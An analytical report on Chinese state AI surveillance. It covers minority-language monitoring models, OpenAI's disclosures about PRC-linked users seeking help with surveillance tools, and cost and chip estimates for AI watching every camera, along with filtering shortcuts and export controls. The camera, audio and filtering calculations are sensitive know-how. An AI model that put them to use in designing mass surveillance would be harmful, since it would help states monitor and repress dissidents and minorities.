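Fujian province's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to link prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and to predict trends in their behaviour. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a face-recognition roll-call that flags inmates who appear angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. Such systems may make prison harsher, but they add little to the regime's security because the inmates are already locked up.

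### Models for minority languages

The authorities find it harder to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean automatically. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and the other large Chinese models perform poorly in these languages. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for so few customers. By official figures, China has about 12 million Uyghurs, about 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and 1.7 million Koreans, and some of them don't speak or read their group's language.

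The state is paying for the work instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. The laboratory plans to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect text, pictures and video from social media, detect the feelings they express, and issue early warnings. It also wants to apply this work to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme. Some of them have large communities that speak the same languages.

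The laboratory's stated reason is that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to damage ethnic unity. By contrast, when a state translation bureau produced speech-translation software for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020, a senior official said the software built bridges between cultures.

The monitoring platform is still being planned and researched, and companies continue to advertise for censors who read Tibetan and Uyghur. In Xinjiang, officials with questionnaires did most of the interpreting, and there is no good evidence yet that a language model has replaced them. The groups that the Chinese state represses most severely are therefore among those whose languages its language models handle worst. More chips would help only up to a point, because developers also need large amounts of text and recorded speech, which are scarce for small languages. The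 state's schools have cut back teaching in minority languages, which may solve the problem another way, because existing models can more easily monitor people who write to one another in Mandarin.

### What users in China asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sometimes bans accounts it links to the Chinese state and publishes what they were doing. The company has an interest in contrasting what it calls "democratic AI" with China's, but it can read the users' requests, which few outsiders can.

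OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users who were writing sales material for a tool to scan foreign social media for calls to attend human rights protests. The users claimed that their findings went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. One also asked ChatGPT to correct the tool's code. This is evidence that somebody was developing the tool, but OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used it.

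The cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) are at an even earlier stage. One user wanted help with promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" to search for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. Chinese police have matched bookings against blacklists since the first phase of the Golden Shield, so the second system may not have needed a language model. OpenAI could not confirm that the government had used either system, and thought the accounts belonged to individuals rather than institutions that had adopted ChatGPT.

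OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. One of the user's reports claimed that 300 operators in one province were working on these operations. The user's reports also described using AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, and write posts. Investigators found online activity that matched some of the claims, including a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, but could not confirm the claims about AI.

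If the reports are accurate, AI was helping a large staff rather than replacing it. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CNN that Chinese officials had heard of AI and thought it might help them "get a little bit better" at the surveillance they were already doing. But OpenAI sees only the people who use its products, so its reports would not cover a police force that runs its own models.

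### Which models and chips the systems use

Anyone can download most of the models these sources name. The law enforcement user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a small program that detects objects in images. All three were public by January 2025. The code in the "Peer Review" case most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the American company Meta published in 2024. Export controls on chips cannot remove access to models that American companies have already released.

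Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to four bits each, as is common, they take up 4 gigabytes, so the model would run on the gaming card in the Yanqi school contract. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which need about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the memory of eight H100s. But DeepSeek also released smaller versions that fit on a single card, and most of the Chinese announcements don't specify a version.

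Reading text takes surprisingly little compute. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it reads. Suppose a government wanted to scan a billion posts a day, each 100 tokens long. With Llama 3.1 8B, the total would be:

10⁹ posts × 100 tokens × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) operations = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations a day

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so around 50 of them would be enough. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, would need about 220 H100s. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could raise that to thousands, but China has roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Video takes much more compute than text, so monitoring every camera needs a separate estimate.

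This suggests that a state doesn't need a frontier model to sort posts by topic or flag obvious dissent. R1 was close to the best American models when it came out, but the police could keep using it after better ones appeared. More capable models would probably help most with the work human reviewers still do, such as understanding a new joke or following a cautious conversation over several months. A lead in chips might delay that kind of surveillance, but none of these sources documents a police force that already has it.

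The evidence on chips is thinner. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state telecoms company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model to servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. The purchase notice doesn't prove that the system works, but it suggests the company thought Chinese chips were good enough. Other evidence concerns the army rather than the police. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that military procurement documents show the army adopting DeepSeek. A Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) found that organisations with ties to the army wanted and used Huawei chips, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind the wider claims.

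Compute may still limit how quickly these systems spread. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, many parts of China lack the computing infrastructure and energy to adopt AI quickly in government services. A county police bureau could therefore be short of computing power even if China as a whole had plenty of chips. Tighter export controls could worsen these local shortages, but the police would need only a small share of China's chips, and Beijing could give the police priority.

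## What it would cost to have AI watch every camera

If a state has too few chips for some kind of AI surveillance, that kind is probably video. A single picture can use as many tokens as a page or two of writing, and cameras produce pictures continuously.

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a rough estimate of what it would cost to have AI watch every camera in the United States. The estimate appears in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, his Dwarkesh Podcast essay about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

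### Patel's estimate

Patel assumes that the country has 100 million cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each of them every 10 seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, and an open-weight model that can read pictures costs $0.10 per million input tokens. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames:

- 10⁸ cameras × 3.15 × 10⁶ frames = 3.15 × 10¹⁴ frames a year
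- 3.15 × 10¹⁴ frames × 1,000 tokens = 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year
- 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens × $0.10 per million = $31.5 billion a year

That is $315 per camera, and in total about 0.1% of what the US economy produces.

The number of cameras is the least certain input, since Patel gives no source for it. A blog post by buddyhuggins (2026), *I spent 7 days evading America's 82 MILLION surveillance cameras*, has a figure that would lower the cost only to about $26 billion, though it is hardly a better source. Any total this large must include many cameras in shops and homes, which the government can't watch unless the owners cooperate or a court orders them to.

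Patel's token count is more plausible. According to mithils3's *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, Google's Gemini models cut large images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels and count 258 tokens per tile. An ordinary high-definition frame needs six tiles, or 1,548 tokens. Gemini's video mode uses only 258 tokens for the whole frame, which is probably enough to see that a street is crowded but not to read a placard. Patel's estimate of 1,000 tokens is between these two counts.

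Patel's price of $0.10 per million input tokens is plausible too. A table from Epoch AI that runs to early 2025 lists several small models at $0.07 to $0.18 per million tokens, averaged across input and output, and input usually costs less than output. But his estimate leaves out the cost of output. If the model wrote a 50-token note about each frame, and output cost four times as much per token as input, the bill would rise by 20%.

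Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union estimates that having Gemini analyse video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. This is consistent with Patel's price, because Gemini's video mode takes one frame a second, or about 930,000 tokens an hour. Watching 100 million cameras this way would cost $88 billion a year. Patel's figure is lower mainly because his model samples each camera less often.

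### The chips China would need

*AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney (Schneier on Security, July 2026), says China has over 600 million surveillance cameras. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the number at 600 to 700 million. At $315 per camera, having AI watch 600 million cameras would cost $189 billion a year, or about 1% of China's economic output.

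No government could buy this much AI at the list price. China's cameras would generate 60 billion tokens a second, while Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all the world's AI providers together process about 5 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference in computing power, because much of the providers' traffic goes to larger models than a camera system needs. Still, a state with this plan would need its own chips, and the number it needed would matter more than the price of a token.

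Suppose the model has 10 billion active parameters, each needing two operations per token as before, and runs on H100s at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed:

- Operations per frame: 1,000 tokens × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10¹³
- Frames per second: 6 × 10⁸ cameras ÷ 10 = 6 × 10⁷
- Operations per second: 6 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²¹
- Operations per second from one H100: 0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴
- Chips: 1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴) = 4 million

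At one frame a minute per camera, China would need about 670,000. The United States has a sixth as many cameras, so it would need the same number to process a frame from each one every 10 seconds.

The 30% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Epoch AI assumed a range of 5% to 30% of peak when it estimated how much work OpenAI's chips could do. At 5%, China would need 24 million H100s. But watching cameras mostly means reading input, which uses chips more efficiently than writing output, and Epoch AI found a compute efficiency of about 65% when it fitted its model of inference to real test runs. At that efficiency, and with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, China would need about 0.9 million.

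One laboratory measurement implies a higher figure. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cerberus*, timed a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card with a bit more than a third of an H100's speed. The model took 8.48 seconds to process 10 frames, so one card could keep up with about 12 cameras. At that rate, China would need around 50 million such cards, equal to some 19 million H100s. A data centre that processed frames from many cameras together would need fewer, but the estimate of 4 million could easily be several times too low or too high.

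If this estimate is roughly right, China could not watch every camera at Patel's rate even if it used all its chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk puts the figure at 2.7 or 2.8 million. The United States would need only about 6% of its chips. This is the clearest example so far of a surveillance project that one country would have enough compute to run and the other would not. But the comparison assumes that police would send every frame to a language model, which a sensible force wouldn't do.

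### Filtering

Most surveillance footage shows nothing happening. A program that costs little to run can throw out the frames in which nothing moves, and a small recognition model can throw out most of the rest, so the expensive model processes only what remains.

Zheng and colleagues built a system of this kind to detect unusual events such as violence or traffic accidents. It first discards static frames, a step that kept more than 99.8% of the anomalies in their tests. A small model then compares the moving parts of each remaining frame with descriptions of normal behaviour at that location, and only suspicious frames go to the 7-billion-parameter model. With anomalies in 1% of frames, the system handled about 58 frames a second on one L40S GPU and lost less than 3% on the usual accuracy measure.

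Filtering is about 50 times faster than running the large model on everything, since that model alone processed 1.2 frames a second. The researchers report a speed-up of about 150 times, but their figures imply that they compared it with a system that processed only 0.4 frames a second. A 50-fold gain would reduce the number of H100s from 19 million to just under 400,000.

Where the filter runs also matters. The small model took a tenth as long per frame as the large one, so if the whole system needs 4 million chips without filtering, running the small model on every frame in a data centre would take 400,000 by itself. Running it in the camera removes that load from the data centre. This table shows how many H100s China would then need, using the 4 million estimate:

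| Frames that reach the large model | One frame every 10 seconds | One frame a minute |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 million | 670,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 33,000 |
| 1% | 40,000 | 6,700 |

Chinese police are already buying equipment that works this way. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents. Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras with built-in vision and language models, which can raise an alarm when a crowd forms. Some agencies keep their old cameras but replace the servers behind them with computers that analyse the video locally, partly to save on cloud costs. Counts of H100-equivalents probably leave out most of this processing power.

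Few people have published estimates of the compute needed to monitor a whole population. The closest estimate for China is in ChinaTalk, which puts the combined use by surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI at about 45,000 H100-equivalents. This figure covers current use rather than what complete monitoring would need, and the author calls it the number he is least confident in. He also notes that chips in the cameras may do the first detection, while tracking people from one camera to another may need data-centre hardware.

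Further savings from filtering may be harder to find. *MoG-VLM* (2026) describes a system that uses motion to choose which frames to focus on, but it runs only 1.17 to 1.31 times as fast as an earlier method. It processes 36 to 44 frames a second on an Nvidia A100, enough for about one camera at full video speed. Patel's system is affordable only because it skips nearly all the video between the frames it samples. If two people take three seconds to hand over a package, a camera sampled every 10 seconds has a 30% chance of catching the exchange, and one sampled every minute has a 5% chance.

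Filters also work best on events that look unusual, and two people planning a strike over lunch look no different from other diners. Giving the software a list of suspicious behaviours isn't enough either. When Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write a list of possible anomalies and searched for matches, they found only 27% of the anomalous frames in one dataset and 22% in another. Their own system learns what is normal at each location and flags departures from it, which would help detect a brawl or a sudden crowd but not people planning a strike over lunch.

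Police can save far more by waiting until they know where to look. After a protest, they might analyse six hours of footage from 500 nearby cameras at one frame a second. That would take about 11 billion tokens and cost roughly $1,100 at Patel's price. Chip shortages will not stop a government from identifying people after a demonstration, as Chinese police did fairly successfully in 2022.

### Listening is cheaper than watching

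Gemini uses 32 tokens for each second of audio, as mithils3 notes, so processing an hour of conversation costs just over one cent at $0.10 per million tokens. Suppose China's 1.4 billion people each spend half an hour a day on the phone. With two people on each call, that makes 350 million hours of calls a day. Processing them all would cost about $1.5 billion a year and take around 31,000 H100s, less than 1% of what the cameras would need.

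Turning the calls into text first would cut this cost about tenfold, though the speech recognition would also need some computing power. Reading the billion social media posts a day in the earlier example would be cheaper still, at $10,000 a day.

Calls and messages are also more likely than street footage to reveal what people are planning. The monitoring that would most help a ruler find organised opponents is therefore among the kinds that need the least computing power, and a country with a small fraction of America's chips could do it. Listening through everyone's phone for 16 hours a day would take far more, about 2 million H100s, although the phones could discard the silence, which would be most of the recording.

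### Whether the cost falls tenfold a year

Patel expects a given level of AI ability to become ten times cheaper every year. The cost of having AI watch every camera in the US would then fall from $30 billion to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and he thinks that by 2030 it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House.

The tenfold rule comes from the early history of language models. In 2024 a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, pointed out that prices had fallen a thousandfold in three years, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in November 2021 to $0.06 for a model with the same score on a test of general knowledge.

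Epoch AI found even steeper price declines. For each of six benchmarks, its researchers identified the cheapest model at each date that matched an older model's score, and fitted a trend to the prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. When the researchers used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200, but they caution that the fastest declines may not last.

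Later studies found slower declines in cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, because newer models often use more tokens to reach an answer. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On a test of scientific knowledge, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the most capable group of models but only 1.7 for the least capable.

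The 1.7 is the more relevant figure for cameras, because a small, cheap model can describe a street scene. Two other estimates are similar. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that prices in the cheapest tier halve every 1.1 years, a factor of 1.9 a year. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts prices for the ability of the models on sale and finds a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or a factor of 1.7. However, all of that fall came before 2026, and Zhu's data don't show that the cost of completing a task fell.

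These studies are imperfect guides because they all measure text, mathematics or code rather than the understanding of video. Zhu also tracks list prices across the whole market, whereas a government would choose the cheapest model that could do the job, and a study that Zhu cites finds that task costs have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. But Epoch AI's own table supports a slow decline in the lowest prices. A model that matched GPT-3 cost $0.10 in July 2024 and $0.07 that October, and the table lists nothing cheaper up to February 2025. Patel's price in March 2026 was also $0.10. Buyers were getting much better models for that money, but the improvement doesn't lower the bill for work that the older models could already do.

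The two rates lead to very different costs:

| | March 2026 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, falling 1.7 times a year | $31.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| United States, falling 10 times a year | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| China, falling 1.7 times a year | $189 billion | $65 billion | $23 billion |
| China, falling 10 times a year | $189 billion | $1.9 billion | $19 million |

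The fast case for 2030 is hard to believe. The 670,000 H100s that the United States would need today use about 700 watts each, so at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour their electricity alone would cost nearly $250 million a year. For the total bill to be $3.2 million, the energy used per frame would have to fall almost 80-fold in four years. But Patel's comparison with the White House doesn't depend on the fast case. If the US bill fell threefold each year, it would be about $390 million by 2030.

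Prices could also rise for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand grows roughly tenfold, and expects a shortage if this continues. For tasks that need a frontier model, such as working out from weeks of footage what a group is doing, prices may fall by much more than a factor of 1.7 a year, but they start far higher.

Falling prices also help a country under export controls less than they help other countries. Part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, which don't reduce the number of H100-equivalents a job takes. Only more efficient models and software reduce that number, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they cut prices by about a factor of three a year.

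A rough calculation suggests that a chip shortage could delay AI monitoring of every camera in China by months or years. If China set aside a tenth of a stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for its cameras, it could check every camera every 10 seconds only after the compute needed per frame had fallen 27-fold. That would take three years if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, and more than six years if it fell by a factor of 1.7. If filters passed on only 5% of frames, the delay would be about three months at the faster rate and six or seven months at the slower one. China's stock is also growing, which would shorten all of these delays.

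### What the estimate leaves out

Patel's figure covers only processing the frames with the model, not storing the video. At 2 megabits a second, an ordinary rate for compressed high-definition footage, 600 million cameras would record about 390 million terabytes a month. Disks to hold that much would cost nearly $8 billion at $20 a terabyte, although many cameras already have recorders. This is small compared with $189 billion, but storage could become the larger expense if AI gets much cheaper.

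Sending the video to a data centre and decoding it there also costs money. *Before AI can see*, by NETINT, which sells video-processing hardware, says newer compression formats save storage and network capacity but take more computing power to decode, up to ten times as much in one case. Analysing the video close to the camera avoids most of the network cost, which gives police another reason to buy the local systems the Financial Times described.

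Describing each frame also falls far short of what Patel means by understanding "every single nook and cranny" of the country. Another model would have to read the descriptions and connect them. If each description is 50 tokens long, reading them all once takes only 5% as many tokens as reading the frames. Using a model ten times as large would add 50% to the original bill, and it would still have to match descriptions of the same person from different cameras.

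Officers would also have to check false alarms. Sampling 600 million cameras every 10 seconds produces 5.2 trillion frames a day. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in 10,000 and each alarm took five minutes to check, the work would require 5.4 million officers a day, more than any police force has. At one error in a million, it would require 54,000. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because software can merge repeated alarms, such as those from a model that mistakes the same coat stand for an intruder every 10 seconds.

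A second model could check the alarms before any officer saw them. With 5.2 million alarms a day, even a model that cost 100 times as much per frame would add about $19 million a year. If it dismissed 99% of the alarms, around 540 officers could review the rest. Acting on the genuine ones would take many more officers, as it did in Xinjiang.

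## How far China's chip supply lags, and the H20 and H200 licences

China has too few chips for AI to watch every camera, but enough for most other kinds of surveillance. How long that shortage lasts depends on how many chips Chinese companies can make, import or smuggle, and on how much computing power they can rent abroad. Policy papers often measure only the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, as a share of Nvidia's. By that measure China is very far behind and will probably fall further behind until at least 2028.

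### How forecasters count chips

Forecasters estimate how much compute a company produces in a year by multiplying the number of chips it makes by the performance of each. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's late 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, takes the performance figures from roadmaps Huawei and Nvidia published that year and uses assumptions for the number of chips.

In McGuire's high case, which he considers very generous to Huawei, the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 4.5 million, 6.75 million and about 10 million. Huawei's compute equals 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's median case halves the number of Huawei chips, which puts Huawei's compute at under 3% of Nvidia's, falling to 1% by 2027.

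In the high case, Huawei's share falls even though its number of chips grows fivefold while Nvidia's little more than doubles. The decline comes entirely from the growing gap in chip performance. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027, up from about five times in 2025.

The difference in performance starts with manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, while Huawei increasingly depends on China's SMIC. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. According to Epoch AI, SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030. Huawei can partly make up for the lower density by making larger chips, but these are more likely to contain a defect, and Nvidia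 is making its chips larger too.

Epoch AI's own forecast starts from memory. A processor can't calculate faster than its memory supplies it with data, so the best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. China makes little HBM, and the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the rule took effect. Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could build in 2026 from each source of memory:

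| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the performance, so it produces about 4% as much compute. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

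The two forecasts agree closely for 2026, but both take future performance from the companies' own announcements, so they could be wrong in the same way. For 2025, McGuire's high case assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, double the highest production target he had seen reported. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000, four times what the US Commerce Department had expected.

That doesn't mean Chinese factories did better than expected. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, contained processors that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a shell company, and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. Without more smuggling, its production will then depend on how quickly Chinese companies can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

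Comparisons of chip specifications also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in training. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C achieved only 60% of an H100's performance. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Forecasts to 2030

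If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The gap narrows because Chinese memory production grows quickly. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold, but the compute it gets from each gigabyte, relative to Huawei, rises from 2.7 times to about 9 times:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
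- 2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could raise Huawei's chip output considerably but would still leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. That much smuggled HBM would be worth over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

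Some people expect China to become self-sufficient much sooner. According to McGuire, this concern was part of why the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips. People who hold this view argue mostly that export controls give China an incentive to make its own chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump made this argument in November 2026, when he said that if the United States didn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". He may well be right that controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but we can't infer from higher demand how quickly SMIC and the memory makers can meet it.

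The most favourable production figures come from an optimistic scenario by Epoch AI. It assumes that by the end of 2030 Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers a month. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei would produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

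Huawei also plans to get around its lack of advanced lithography by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a process three or four generations ahead of SMIC's. Export controls don't restrict most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei's first phone chip to use the technique, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit area than its predecessor.

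AI chips are harder because they are larger. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips are free of defects. At the same rate of defects per square millimetre, only 12% of large AI chips would be. A stack needs two good layers, so the share of working stacks, before any mistakes in bonding, would be:

- Phone chips: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%
- AI chips: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4%

Huawei doesn't plan an AI chip with stacked circuits until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship one in 2028. Huawei could advance faster after 2030, because splitting the processor into several smaller pieces would improve the odds and the company has beaten outside estimates before. A faster advance much before 2030 seems unlikely.

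All these forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia, which is also advancing, but they still imply rapid growth from what China has now. Epoch AI estimates China's stock at around 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the optimistic 2030 case, a single year's output would be about ten times that, well above the roughly 4 million that watching every camera might take.

The memory shortage may also affect surveillance less than other uses of AI. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 production, doesn't need HBM. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input. This stage takes a lot of calculation but moves less data than writing an answer does. Monitoring is mostly reading, so the chip is fairly well suited to police work, although nobody has shown that police are buying it.

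### Other sources of compute

Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is not China's share of American compute. Nvidia sells its chips all over the world, including to China, and both countries have other chipmakers. McGuire estimates that in 2025 Google's AI chips provided about 34% as much compute as Nvidia's. He puts the output of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, at up to 12% of Huawei's. Adding one company to each side changes his 5% figure only slightly:

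5% × 1.12 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 4.2%

Imports and rented chips make a much bigger difference. Before the newest US rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If so, renting and smuggling would add about two-thirds to the compute Chinese companies get from chips made at home or imported legally.

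Legal imports can be large even when the best chips are banned. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes the cards as less powerful products that comply with the export controls. To comply, a card has to score below 4,800 on the controls' performance measure, while an H100 scores about 15,800. Three million cards could therefore add at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is as much as Huawei's entire production for 2026. Some of the cards may not be delivered, and their real performance may be lower. Still, the orders show that a forecast of Huawei's production can leave out a large part of China's chip supply.

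The scale of smuggling is much harder to measure. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, passed billions of dollars' worth of them to Chinese AI developers, and Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* describes growing suspicions. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, and the United States has never allowed China to buy it. Such patterns might show what kind of chip a developer used, but not how many it used or whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad.

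Prices suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A comparable Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan.

### Renting chips abroad

For several years Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The department didn't say whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing time to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised that providing computing power was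 a service outside its export rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule to stop this. Exporters will need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equal to about 750 H100s. This is the same measure used for single chips, added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones.

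The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule was due to take effect on publication, which was expected on 19 November according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

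Chinese companies think the rule matters. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", and shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% the next day, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement, because a Chinese customer can conceal its identity by using a company registered elsewhere, and the data centre has to find out who really owns that company.

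The department's legal authority is also uncertain. Before issuing the rule, it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing. WilmerHale notes that this appeared to assume existing law was not enough. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 to address smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Location checks would help find a server moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but they would not reveal whether a server in Singapore was being used by customers in Shenzhen.

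The restrictions on renting chips abroad probably matter less for surveillance than for Chinese AI companies. A police force would surely prefer to use chips at home, because renting them abroad would mean sending its citizens' phone calls and camera footage to a foreign data centre, where American officials might find out about it. But if a company like ByteDance can no longer train its models in Malaysia, it will need more chips in China, and the police will have more competition for them.

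The 750-chip limit is also high compared with what text monitoring needs. As calculated earlier, about 50 H100s could sort a billion social media posts a day with a small model.

### The H20 and H200 licences

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, giving it less processing power than its best chips so that it would comply with export controls. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed in July to let them resume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But Chinese officials discouraged the country's largest technology companies from using the H20 and banned some purchases.

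In December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25% fee. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, with the same processing power as an H100 and faster memory. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) noted the odd result that the older and weaker A100 and H100 remained restricted.

The formal rule followed in January 2026 and let the Commerce Department judge each application individually, where previously it had been expected to refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: chip companies could ship at most half as many of these chips to China as to American customers, buyers had to pass checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

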